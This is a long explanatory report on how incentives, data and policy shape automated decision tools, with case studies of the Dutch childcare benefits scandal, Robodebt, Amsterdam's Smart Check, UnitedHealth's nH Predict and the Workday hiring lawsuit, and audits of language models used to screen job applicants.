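In other cases, the costs or benefits fall on people outside the transaction. A lender that avoids risky student loans may be maximising its profit, but Cofone and Strandburg note that society might want it to take more risk, because other people also benefit from a borrower's education. Pretrial detention is a more extreme example, since the court doesn't bear the loss of a detained defendant's wages.

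The claim that prejudice reduces profit also applies to fewer cases than it seems to. In a competitive market, a lender loses profit by refusing profitable customers but gains by refusing or overcharging unprofitable ones, whatever made them unprofitable. In the mortgage study by Fuster and colleagues, better predictions made interest rates more unequal between groups. A competitive market would push lenders towards those predictions.

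### How decision subjects respond

The people a tool scores have their own interests, and they change their behaviour to get a better result. Slee (2019), in *The incompatible incentives of private sector AI*, argues that they will do this when they have the means, the change affects their score and the decision matters to them. The last condition always holds for high-stakes tools. Slee calls algorithms that classify people "incentive-incompatible", meaning that the algorithms stop working as designed if everyone follows their own incentives.

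One of his own examples shows that this does not always hold. If people who would be good at a job can get a degree much more easily than others, only they will find it worth the effort, and employers can keep relying on degrees. If a degree is equally easy for everyone to get, it stops separating good applicants from bad ones.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models the problem as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting people, and Contestant, who sees the rule, can change his data at a cost. Jury wants to classify people correctly according to their original data, while Contestant wants to be accepted at the lowest cost. In the paper's example, a school notices that children from homes with many books do well. If the school uses the number of books to select pupils, parents can buy books that nobody reads.

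The simplest defence is to raise the passing score. Suppose a college wants to admit everyone whose true test score is at least 60. A place is worth 1,000 dollars to each applicant, and coaching adds one point for every 100 dollars without improving the applicant's ability. Applicants will buy up to ten points, so the college sets the passing score at 70, which exactly those applicants with a true score of at least 60 can reach.

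Hardt and colleagues found efficient methods that come close to the best possible rule for a broad class of costs, including the cost of buying books. In tests on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even with only a little gaming. For costs in general, they proved that even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so there is almost certainly no efficient method that always works. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that no efficient method can always find even a locally optimal rule, unless two classes of problems that computer scientists believe to be different are the same.

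Raising the bar makes the college's decisions accurate, but an applicant with a true score of 62 now has to spend 800 dollars on coaching to get a place she already deserved. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call the average of such costs among qualified people the "social burden". They proved that, for a broad class of costs, any accuracy an institution gains by guarding against gaming increases this burden. They suggest choosing a bar between the one that ignores gaming and the one that is most accurate. A disaster relief organisation, for example, wants to keep out false claims but shouldn't make victims spend heavily to prove their need.

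The burden is heavier for people who find it harder to adapt. Suppose applicants in group A still pay 100 dollars a point, but those in group B live far from any coaching and pay 250, so group B applicants can afford at most four points. The college has to use the same cutoff for everyone.

| Bar | Lowest true score admitted, group A | Lowest true score admitted, group B |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 54 | 60 |
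| 67 | 57 | 63 |
| 70 | 60 | 66 |

The correct answer in both columns is 60, but no single cutoff produces it in both. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan proved in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) that in such cases any sensible rule admits unqualified people from the group with lower costs, rejects qualified people from the group with higher costs, or does both.

Subsidizing coaching for the disadvantaged group can hurt the applicants it is meant to help. Suppose the college mainly wants to avoid turning away qualified applicants, so it sets the bar at 64. It then pays half of group B's coaching costs. Applicants in group B can now afford eight points, so the college raises the bar to 68 and wrongly admits fewer people from group A. But an applicant in group B with a true score of 62, who used to need two points for $500, now needs six for $750. Nobody in either group is better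 off. Hu and colleagues show that this can happen, not that subsidies usually do harm. If the college had kept the bar at 64, the subsidy would have made coaching cheaper for group B without hurting anyone in group A.

These results come from models in which people know the rule and respond to it perfectly. Milli and colleagues used 301,536 US credit scores to examine whether the pattern might hold in lending. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid, so raising the score required for a loan increased the burden on creditworthy Black borrowers more than on creditworthy white borrowers. The scores were real, but the researchers assumed a value for the difficulty of raising a score by one point, so the study supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

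Calling all of this "gaming" assumes that the deployer's test is fair. Laufer and colleagues describe an imaginary law graduate who is a competent lawyer but takes golf lessons because elite firms hire people who "fit". Golf has nothing to do with the job. If the firm values it because it tends to pick out privileged white men, her lessons serve the public by defeating the firm's purpose. Breaking the rules can also serve a tool's purpose. Slee cites research by Jennifer Raso on welfare caseworkers in Ontario, who at times entered false data so that the software would produce the result they thought was right.

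Slee argues that deployers need extra rules, which he calls guardrails, to limit how people may respond to a tool. Someone who gets a bad score because the tool is wrong about their unusual life can then be punished again, under these rules, for trying to avoid that score. He thinks companies should not write the rules alone, because they can profit from behaviour that their own rules forbid. His evidence comes mostly from internet platforms such as YouTube, which earns money from popular videos until a scandal forces it to act. It is less clear that banks or welfare agencies behave the same way.

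People may also hurt themselves to improve a score. The child protection tool in the Pittsburgh area can give a higher risk score to families that have had contact with social services. Eubanks warned that families might therefore avoid the services that help them, and that the tool could create the abuse it is meant to prevent. The fear is reasonable, but Slee, who repeats it, gives no figures on how many families have avoided services for this reason.

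Designers can reduce some of these harms. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) offers a training method that lets designers trade some accuracy for better social outcomes. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) gives an example, with numbers chosen for illustration, in which a decision-maker reduces both unfairness and manipulation at a small loss to itself. A deployer that bears none of the burden has little reason to accept even a small loss unless someone requires it to.

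## What happened when tools were used to find fraud and limit care?

Welfare offices save money immediately when they stop a payment, and so do health insurers when they end a nursing home stay. If incentives distort these tools, the harm should be easiest to find here. There has been a lot of harm, but in the most famous case the software caused less of it than most people think.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

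The Dutch state pays part of working parents' childcare costs, up to 96% for families on low incomes. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the state pays in advance and works out the correct amount afterwards, so many families have to repay something even when nobody has done anything wrong. About 583,000 households received the benefit, according to the privacy regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens.

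From April 2013 to November 2019, the benefits office, then part of the tax authority, ran a risk model every month on new and changed applications for childcare and rent benefit. Staff checked the highest-scoring applications by hand and decided what to pay. The tool was a machine learning model, parts of which adjusted automatically with experience, and staff could not see what had raised a score.

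One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Ministerie van Financiën said in a letter to parliament, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022), that foreign nationality raised the chance of a manual check but was never enough on its own to trigger one. A second input, the age of a person's citizen service number, was meant to show how long they had been in the country. In one of the government's comparisons, people without Dutch nationality made up 21% of those selected and 4% of all recipients. The selected group was also poorer and more often single, so the nationality input may explain only part of that gap. The privacy regulator ruled in 2020 that using nationality this way was unlawful and discriminatory, and the finance minister was later fined 2.75 million euros, as Computable reported.

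The Ministerie van Financiën's *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* shows what staff did with the applications that the model selected between 2014 and 2019:

| | Childcare benefit | Rent benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Applications selected | 26,054 | 66,828 |
| Benefit stopped | 39% | 39% |
| Benefit lowered | 24% | 29% |
| Benefit unchanged | 30% | 26% |
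| Benefit raised | 7% | 6% |
| Average change | −€4,488 | −€896 |

Staff cut or stopped the benefit in about two-thirds of cases, but this hit rate partly counts people who did not answer a letter. Staff stopped childcare benefit 10,181 times, and in 6,699 of those cases they had sent one letter asking for evidence and no reminder, although the law required a reminder first. A model trained on such outcomes would get better at finding people who don't answer letters.

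### How much of the harm came from the model?

Until the end of 2019, the office applied the law very strictly. If a family's childcare cost 12,000 euros a year, the state advanced 11,000, and the parents paid only 900 of the remaining 1,000, the office could reclaim all 11,000 because of the 100-euro shortfall. A missing signature could have the same result. If staff also labelled the parents as fraudsters, any debt above 3,000 euros automatically counted as deliberate or grossly negligent, and the parents lost the right to repay in instalments. Poorer families owed the most because they had received the most, and some lost their homes.

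These rules applied regardless of how an application had reached an official's desk. To test whether the model made things worse, the benefits office compared 1,200 files that the model had selected with 1,200 from other checks, in a study published by the Eerste Kamer as *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024). For childcare benefit, the comparison files came from a simple rule that picked out people with large benefits. The government later recognised 146 of 500 people in the model's group as victims of the scandal, and 145 of 500 in the comparison group. Staff had telephoned the model's group slightly more often and marked more of them for future manual checks (233 of 600, against 186 of 600), though this seldom led to new demands for evidence.

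The office was investigating itself, although two outside professors checked the design and results. Its comparison group for rent benefit also turned out to be unsuitable. Still, the childcare result is hard to explain if the model was the main cause of the harsh treatment. The study did not examine whether the model had chosen the right people, so it does not rebut the finding of discrimination. Foreign parents were more likely to have their cases handled by an official who applied ruinous rules.

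Most victims seem not to have been selected by the model. When the ministry counted, 5,439 of the people the model had selected were recognised victims. By the end of 2025 there were 43,753 recognised victims in all, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), which would make the model's share about one in eight. That is probably too low, because recognition continued after the first count, the data for 2013 were incomplete, and the office had also passed the scores to other investigations. Even if the true share were twice as high, the model would have selected only a quarter of the victims.

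The exact number of parents wrongly accused of fraud is uncertain. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, republished by the Pulitzer Center, puts it at nearly 35,000. The official total of 43,753 is broader because it also includes parents whose benefit the office stopped without looking at their case individually, or from whom it demanded too many documents.

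In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation they were not entitled to. The state secretary responsible rejected the claim in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), because the office's postal records show only that it sent a standard letter, not whether or how the parent replied. Settling the question would require reassessing every parent, which the state secretary has refused to do.

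### Who gained from reclaiming the money?

According to Amnesty International, the tax authority had to show that its new fraud detection methods recovered enough money to cover their cost. This rewarded officials for reclaiming as much as possible, whether or not the accusations were right. The case closely fits the incentive claim, but nobody has compared the authority with a similar one that had no such requirement, and politicians were also demanding action on fraud.

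Multiplying the averages in the table by the number of selections gives cuts of about 117 million euros in childcare benefit. By the end of 2025, the state had paid more than 1.7 billion euros in compensation (Eerste Kamer, 2026). The two sums cover different groups of people, so their difference is not the state's net loss. But the savings came years before the compensation, and the officials who had to meet a recovery target did not have to budget for those payments.

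The office says that it cannot check every application by hand and that the model was also meant to protect applicants. This defence is partly reasonable, because in a scheme that pays in advance, catching a mistake in March can save a family from a large debt in December. The office also points out that the model never decided anyone's benefit. But parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer, so they could not correct the mistake.

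Advisory bodies warned in 2016 and 2017 that the benefits system could ruin people financially, and the scandal became public in 2018. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the parents had stood no chance for years. It blamed the cabinet, parliament, two ministries, the courts and the tax authority, as Nextens reported. The cabinet resigned the following month. By then, the office had abandoned the model because it broke privacy law.

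### The same harm from simple arithmetic

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, shows that a fixed rule can cause such a disaster without machine learning. Welfare payments depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office held only yearly totals, so the government divided the total by 26 and treated the result as the person's fortnightly income.

A woman might earn 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other half. She correctly reports no income while on benefits. Her yearly income is 26,000 dollars, and the rule spreads this evenly, at 1,000 dollars a fortnight. She therefore appears to have hidden 1,000 dollars in each of the 13 fortnights when she was unemployed. The government sent people in this position debt notices and left them to disprove the debts, sometimes with payslips that were years old.

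Every figure in this calculation was correct, and no model had learned from past prejudice. The government had included the expected savings in its budget. In 2019 it conceded in court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful, and it eventually repaid or cancelled more than A$1.7 billion in debts. A royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023.

Michigan's MiDAS system, introduced in 2013, used rules to look for mismatches in unemployment claims and could issue a finding of fraud without human review. The state then demanded the money back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount. MiDAS falsely accused 40,000 people, according to the Pulitzer Center.

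### Amsterdam tries to build a fair one

Amsterdam began work on Smart Check in 2019, knowing what had happened with childcare benefits. The city's caseworkers read each welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city hoped a model could do the first screening and lead to fewer, more accurate investigations. It expected to save 2.4 million euros a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

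Smart Check was a model trained on about 3,400 past investigations. The designers chose a type of model whose workings people can follow, and limited it to 15 inputs, such as assets and earlier benefits. They left out gender, age and nationality, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* sets out the city's plan, in which one employee would check each flag, a second would investigate, and a third would make the decision.

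The city also tested the model for bias before using it, which Rotterdam had never done with a similar tool. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
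| Wrong flags, out of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated Dutch applicants worse by the last measure and non-Dutch applicants worse by the others. The city used the measure in the second row as its test of fairness because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The model failed that test, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as Western nationals to be wrongly flagged.

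To correct this, the designers changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose cases had merited investigation and more to those whose cases had not, and did the reverse for Western applicants. The gap in wrongful flags between the two groups almost disappeared, but other gaps grew, including the one between full-time parents and everyone else. Internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

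In mid-2023 the city ran it on nearly 1,600 real applications. The bias came back the other way round:

| | First model | Caseworkers | Corrected model in the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality more often wrongly flagged | Non-Dutch | Dutch | Dutch |
| Sex more often wrongly flagged | Men, by 14% | Women | Women, by 22% |

The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding applications that merited investigation. Lighthouse Reports convincingly attributes the extra flags to the training data, in which more than half of the cases had merited investigation. Caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people, so the model greatly overestimated how many applications needed investigating. Raising its threshold would probably have fixed this, but nobody has explained the reversed bias.

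Some of the gap may have been due to chance. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged a tenth of everyone, a 22% gap would mean it wrongly flagged about 88 women and 72 men. A difference of 16 people can easily arise by chance in a group that size. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year of testing, which would have helped to show whether chance was the cause.

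Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. The project had cost roughly 500,000 euros, plus 35,000 for a consultancy. Applications went back to the caseworkers, whose decisions the city had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that returning to the caseworkers was also a decision. His objection is fair, since the city made no systematic attempt to correct the caseworkers' bias after measuring it.

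But lower error rates would not have answered another objection from the city's welfare recipients. A council that represents them told the city in 2022 that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

### Paid to refuse care

US health insurers can profit by refusing to pay for care. Medicare pays private insurers a fixed sum for each older person who chooses a private plan, and the insurer keeps what it does not spend, within limits. UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, has used a tool called nH Predict, which compares a patient with earlier patients to predict how many days of nursing home or rehabilitation care they will need.

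In November 2023 the families of two members who had died sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota. They allege that the company used nH Predict's predictions to cut off care that doctors considered necessary, and that more than 90% of the denials patients appealed were overturned. UnitedHealth replies that the tool only helps to plan care, and that the company bases coverage decisions on Medicare's rules. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of good faith to continue. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations are true.

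The 90% figure, even if right, covers only refusals that were appealed, so it does not show that the tool is wrong nine times out of ten. The families also allege that only about 0.2% of members appeal. At that rate, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals, 18 of them successful, and nobody would know how many of the other 9,980 refusals were wrong. People with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal. A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2024 that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for this kind of care rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. That finding is firmer than the allegations, but the rate includes refusals for every reason, so it does not show what nH Predict contributed.

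Medicare has since built a similar incentive into its public plan, which used to pay for most treatment without prior approval. Under a programme called WISeR, which began in six states in January 2026, private contractors use AI to help review requests for procedures that the government considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes and implanted nerve stimulators. The contractors choose their own technology and receive a share of the spending they prevent.

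The government argues that unnecessary procedures cost taxpayers money and can injure patients. It also requires a licensed clinician to make every refusal, lets doctors resubmit requests, and ties part of the contractors' pay to the quality of their work. These are real safeguards, though clinicians may still defer to the software's advice.

An invented example shows how much depends on appeals. A contractor receives 10% of averted spending, so refusing an 8,000-dollar procedure earns it 800 dollars. The government takes back the 800 dollars and charges a penalty of 7,200 whenever an appeal overturns a refusal. If q is the chance of that happening, a refusal earns on average

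(1 − q) × 800 − q × 7,200 = 800 − 8,000q

Refusing is profitable only if q is below 10%. Suppose a refusal is plainly wrong, nine out of ten appeals against such refusals succeed, and one patient in 50 appeals. Then q is 1.8%, and the contractor still gains 656 dollars on average. If half the patients appealed, q would be 45% and the contractor would lose 2,800 dollars on average. Even a severe penalty may therefore deter few wrongful refusals when patients are too ill or too confused to appeal.

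### Incentives, data, policy or appeals?

Few people appealed in the Dutch case either. The model's 92,882 selections led to about 3,700 formal objections, or 4%. In the benefits office's sample of 600 childcare files from the model, 67 people objected or asked for a review, and 46 of them succeeded. Many people who never objected had probably lost money they were entitled to. The lack of appeals helps explain why the office could go on making mistakes for years, though not why it made them in the first place.

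Biased data explain less about these cases than public debate suggests. They may explain the problems with the first version of Smart Check, which learned from earlier investigations. But the designers of the Dutch model chose to include nationality as an input, and Robodebt had no training data. Harsh policy best explains how badly Dutch families suffered, because people selected by a simple rule became victims just as often as those the model selected.

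Incentives are harder to separate from policy, because the wish to recover money helped produce the strict rules. Amsterdam also expected to save money, but it gave up its tool, partly because it had measured wrongful flags and let outsiders see the results. The childcare scandal had also changed the city's incentives by making a biased algorithm politically dangerous.

That change has not gone very far. Cursor's *State Commission* reports that a Dutch state commission on discrimination called in 2026 for an end to data-driven profiling. The University of Amsterdam's *Risk profiling by the government* (2026) quotes the commission's explanation that agencies continue because profiling seems an efficient way to catch many offenders with few staff, and because politicians want action on fraud. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam and opposed Smart Check, asked why the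 city did not build an algorithm to find people entitled to welfare who have not applied. Such a tool would face many of the same technical problems, but the city would pay out more money each time it worked.

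## Does automated screening of job applicants discriminate, and does it work?

Amazon abandoned a hiring model that had learned the company's past preference for men. According to ITPro's *Workday hit with claims its AI hiring systems are discriminatory*, the model learned from ten years of hiring data and marked applicants down for signs that they were women, such as a reference to an all-women college. The story came out in 2018 and became the standard example of a hiring tool that learns from past prejudice.

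An employer can now screen applicants without training its own model. It can give a general-purpose language model a job advertisement and a résumé and ask whether to interview the applicant. The model has never seen that employer's past decisions, so it cannot copy them, but it may have learned prejudices from the text it was trained on.

### The same résumé under two names

Researchers look for such prejudices with a method economists developed for testing human employers. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Those with distinctively White names got 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. Kline, Rose and Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies and found a callback gap of 1.6 percentage points within the same employer. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026)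 adapts that experiment to fourteen language models.

They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and invented four pairs of applicants for each, 24,024 pairs in total. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and differed only in their names. They showed the model one applicant at a time and required a "yes" or "no" answer on whether to offer a phone interview.

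Only the pairs with two different answers provide evidence about race. GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model from OpenAI, gave different answers in 1,396 pairs. It accepted only the White applicant in 953 of them and only the Black applicant in 443, a gap of (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. If names made no difference, each count would be about 698, and chance would rarely move it by more than 40.

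The other thirteen models came out in 2024 or later, and none of them significantly favoured White applicants. Nine favoured Black applicants and four had no clear gap. A second set of pairs, which differed in sex, gave similar results. These are some of the models with results on both:

| Model | Race gap in points | Gender gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 2.12 for White names | 1.92 for men |
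| Claude 3 Haiku | None clear | 5.80 for women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 for Black names | 2.12 for women |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.67 for Black names | 0.18 for women |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.37 for Black names | None clear |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | None clear | None clear |

Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' efforts to make models behave well first overcorrected the old bias and then came closer to neutrality. They did not test this explanation, and they had only one model from 2023, so part of the change may be peculiar to that model. An employer also can't tell from a model's age how large its race gap is. The largest gap among the newer models, 3.01 points in favour of Black names, was in a small version of Meta's Llama, while a larger Llama from the same year had no clear gap.

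Of the newer models, only the small Llama had a race gap above the 1.6 points that Kline and colleagues found among human recruiters. The comparison is rough because the possible size of a gap depends on the share of applicants accepted, and a model may accept most applicants while a company calls back few. Still, an employer that drops these models because of such gaps goes back to recruiters who also discriminate. Field experiments in 30 countries have found widespread racial and ethnic discrimination in hiring, with little change over time.

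### Why other audits disagree

*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) collects earlier audits, which had differing results. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a computer can rank résumés by how closely they resemble a job description. The models favoured female-associated names in only 11.1% of cases. Gaebler and colleagues (2024) had language models assess applicants for teaching jobs and found moderate disparities by race and gender. An and colleagues (2025) had a GPT model score about 361,000 résumés, and it gave higher scores to women and lower scores to Black men.

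Keita and colleagues' own experiment shows how much results depend on what researchers ask the model to do. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. They asked five models to estimate a salary, suggest jobs and write a short assessment, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average salary estimate was 1% to 2.8% higher for the male versions. With GPT-4o-mini as a recruiter, the difference was $899. Differences by race were less consistent.

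One of the five was a DeepSeek model, and a DeepSeek model in Gao and colleagues' audit favored women for interviews. The two studies may have used different versions, but the same model could favor women for interviews and still offer them lower pay.

The salary gap also depends on what counts as a sign of gender. The male versions described the applicant in phrases like "technical lead", and the female versions in phrases like "people manager". When both versions used the same descriptions, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models acting as recruiters, but in only one of four acting as experts. Where this effect was detectable, it made up between a third and three fifths of the gap. The rest came from the descriptions, which the researchers had added. That portion of the gap is weaker evidence of discrimination, because employers may pay a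 technical lead more than a people manager.

Results also depend on the instructions given to the model. Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that telling a model not to discriminate stopped working once they added realistic context. The resulting bias favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, several times the gaps in Gao and colleagues' short, standardised test. An earlier study of hiring emails found that the acceptance rate varied across 820 templates for the request.

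An average can also hide opposite errors. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, asked mid-sized open-source models about calling back equally qualified men and women for 332,044 real job postings. The models recommended fewer callbacks for women in male-dominated occupations and more in occupations associated with women. Suppose a model favours men by five points for 500 construction jobs and women by five points for 500 nursing jobs. An audit that averaged across all 1,000 jobs would find no gap, even though the model steers both sexes into traditional work. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford study that found tools could pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role.

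Other employers may use a model only to summarise résumés. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly a million such summaries by four models. The facts stayed largely the same when the name changed, but the praise and criticism varied slightly, mainly in the most extreme summaries. In a simulation where another model then judged the candidates, these variations made decisions less stable but did not consistently hurt one group. Some applicants could still lose an interview because of their names while others gain one, and an audit of average gaps could miss both.

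A test that changes only the name on a résumé would have missed the penalty Amazon's model gave to graduates of all-women colleges, since both résumés in a pair would list the same college. Researchers have to vary such details separately. In one study, GPT-4 ranked résumés lower when they listed awards related to disability. In another, models suggested less prestigious jobs to people who wrote in African American English.

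*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) found that language models used as screeners also have a bias unrelated to the applicant's identity: they favour text they generated themselves. The experiment compared 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI became common with equivalent résumés produced by language models. An applicant who happens to use the same model as the employer can therefore gain an advantage over someone who writes her own résumé, regardless of which of them would be better at the job.

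### Does a high score mean a good employee?

A lottery would pass nearly all of these audits because it gives every group the same chance. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a call centre and 200 of them would do the job well. If the employer picks 100 applicants at random, only about 20 of them will do the job well, the same share as among all applicants. If the employer uses a tool with some validity, meaning that its scores predict how people perform, 50 of the 100 might do the job well.

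Narayanan argues that vendors have exploited this difference. They advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as he knows, none has let independent researchers test validity. He is most sceptical of tools that infer personality from recorded video interviews or from games, such as one that measures how long an applicant waits before popping a virtual balloon. When journalists tested Retorio, a video analysis tool, it gave the same video a much higher score after they digitally added a bookshelf to the background.

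Narayanan hypothesizes that employers buy ineffective screening tools because they don't much care whether the tools work. Traditional interviews are not very effective either, so an employer that replaces them with a useless tool may lose little and save a good deal of money. He thinks that such tools do harm even if they treat every group equally, because applicants have to perform for a machine and guess what will earn a good score. Employers mostly use them for jobs in shops and call centres, and rarely to hire the psychologists and engineers who build them. Comparing how one tool treats different groups can't detect this difference in who gets screened.

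His argument is weaker for software that checks whether an applicant has the required licence or experience. Workday, a large vendor of personnel software, describes its tools in roughly this way, saying that they only compare the qualifications in an application with those the employer has asked for (Fortune, 2025). One tool, Candidate Skills Match, extracts skills from the advertisement and the application and rates the match from "strong" to "low". In a lawsuit, Workday said that it does not "assess or predict applicants' likelihood of success in a role".

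If so, the rating is less ambitious than a personality score, and a recruiter can check it by reading the two documents. But an employer that interviews only strong matches is still assuming that they will do better work. Workday says that it rigorously tests its products for harm to protected groups, and in 2025 it announced two outside accreditations for developing AI responsibly, but these public assurances don't address job performance.

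Testing whether a screening tool predicts job performance is harder than testing it for bias, because an employer sees only how well the people it hires perform (the "selective labels" problem). The employer would have to hire some applicants with low scores and compare their performance with that of its other hires. The performance ratings would come from managers, who may be biased themselves. Audits with invented applicants can't test a tool's predictions because they produce no data on job performance.

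### When many employers use one tool

A rejection matters less if the next employer might judge the applicant differently. Suppose ten employers each have a 30% chance of wrongly screening out a good applicant. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.3 to the tenth power, or about six in a million. If all ten use the same score with the same cutoff, that chance is 30%.

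Researchers call this situation algorithmic monoculture. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that it can lead to worse hiring overall even when the shared tool is more accurate than any one employer's own judgement. A small example shows how. Two firms have one job each, and the same three people apply to both. Only one of them, Mei, is any good. The firms choose in random order, and the second can't hire the person whom the first has taken. A firm that reads the résumés itself ranks Mei first 65% of the time, and second or third 17.5% of the time each. The tool ranks her first 75% of the time, and second or third 12.5% each. The firms' own rankings are independent, but the tool gives both firms the same one. Each firm's chance of hiring Mei is then:

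| | The other firm reads résumés itself | The other firm uses the tool |
|---|---|---|
| This firm reads résumés itself | 45% | 42% |
| This firm uses the tool | 52% | 44% |

Each firm is better off with the tool whatever the other does, so both buy it. The chance that either of them hires Mei then falls from 91% to 87.5%. When the tool ranks her last, the second firm repeats the first one's mistake, whereas a fresh reading of the résumés would often have corrected it. The loss would disappear if the tool were accurate enough.

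Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed measuring the effect by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems erred independently. If three employers each reject half of all applicants, independent decisions would leave 12.5% rejected by all three. If the true figure is 30%, the ratio is 2.4. The paper's tests used standard research datasets, not data from real hiring. Sharing training data reliably made systems fail the same people, but results for systems built on the same underlying model were mixed.

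### The case against Workday

Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software. According to the plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday*, who cite a Workday witness, people submitted over 356 million applications through it in 2024 and employers made over 27 million offers. The software does not necessarily rate an applicant the same way for every employer, because each employer can switch the AI features on or off, and a skills match depends on the job as well as the person.

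Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's screening tools and that every one rejected him, sometimes within hours. The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its AI on employers' existing workforces and so reproduces their biases. They also allege that Mobley's degree from Morehouse College could have indicated his race. Workday denies these claims, as Columbus' BIN 1230 reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* (2026).

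A hundred rejections in a row suggest a common cause but don't identify it. The cause could be the screening software, prejudice among employers, or a poor fit between the applicant and the jobs. Someone with an average chance of an offer, about 7.6% per application, would have less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of getting no offers from 100 applications, while someone with a 1% chance per application would have a 37% chance.

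Judge Rita Lin has let the disparate impact claim proceed but rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate. She also had to decide whether the law covers a vendor that does not do the hiring itself. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that she did not accept that Workday was an "employment agency", but found it plausible that employers had made it their agent by delegating to it the work of rejecting and advancing candidates.

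In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which people aged 40 or over can choose to join. Workday objected that applicants had different qualifications and that employers used its features differently. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) concludes that the applicants still share a common question, whether the system disadvantages older people, but does not find that it does. At this stage the plaintiffs needed little more than plausible allegations, and the order's direct effect was to let Mobley notify other applicants of the lawsuit.

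On 22 June 2026, Lin ruled that the plaintiffs could also sue under California law, even over applicants and jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. She let stand a claim that the software screens out disabled people through proxies such as gaps in employment history. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not added it properly, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* also reports the California ruling.

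In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked to sue on behalf of much larger classes, covering race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November, Workday opposed this and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday argues that no evidence shows its AI ever scored most of these people, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data contain no ages. If the data do lack ages, they can't show directly whether the tools disadvantage older applicants.

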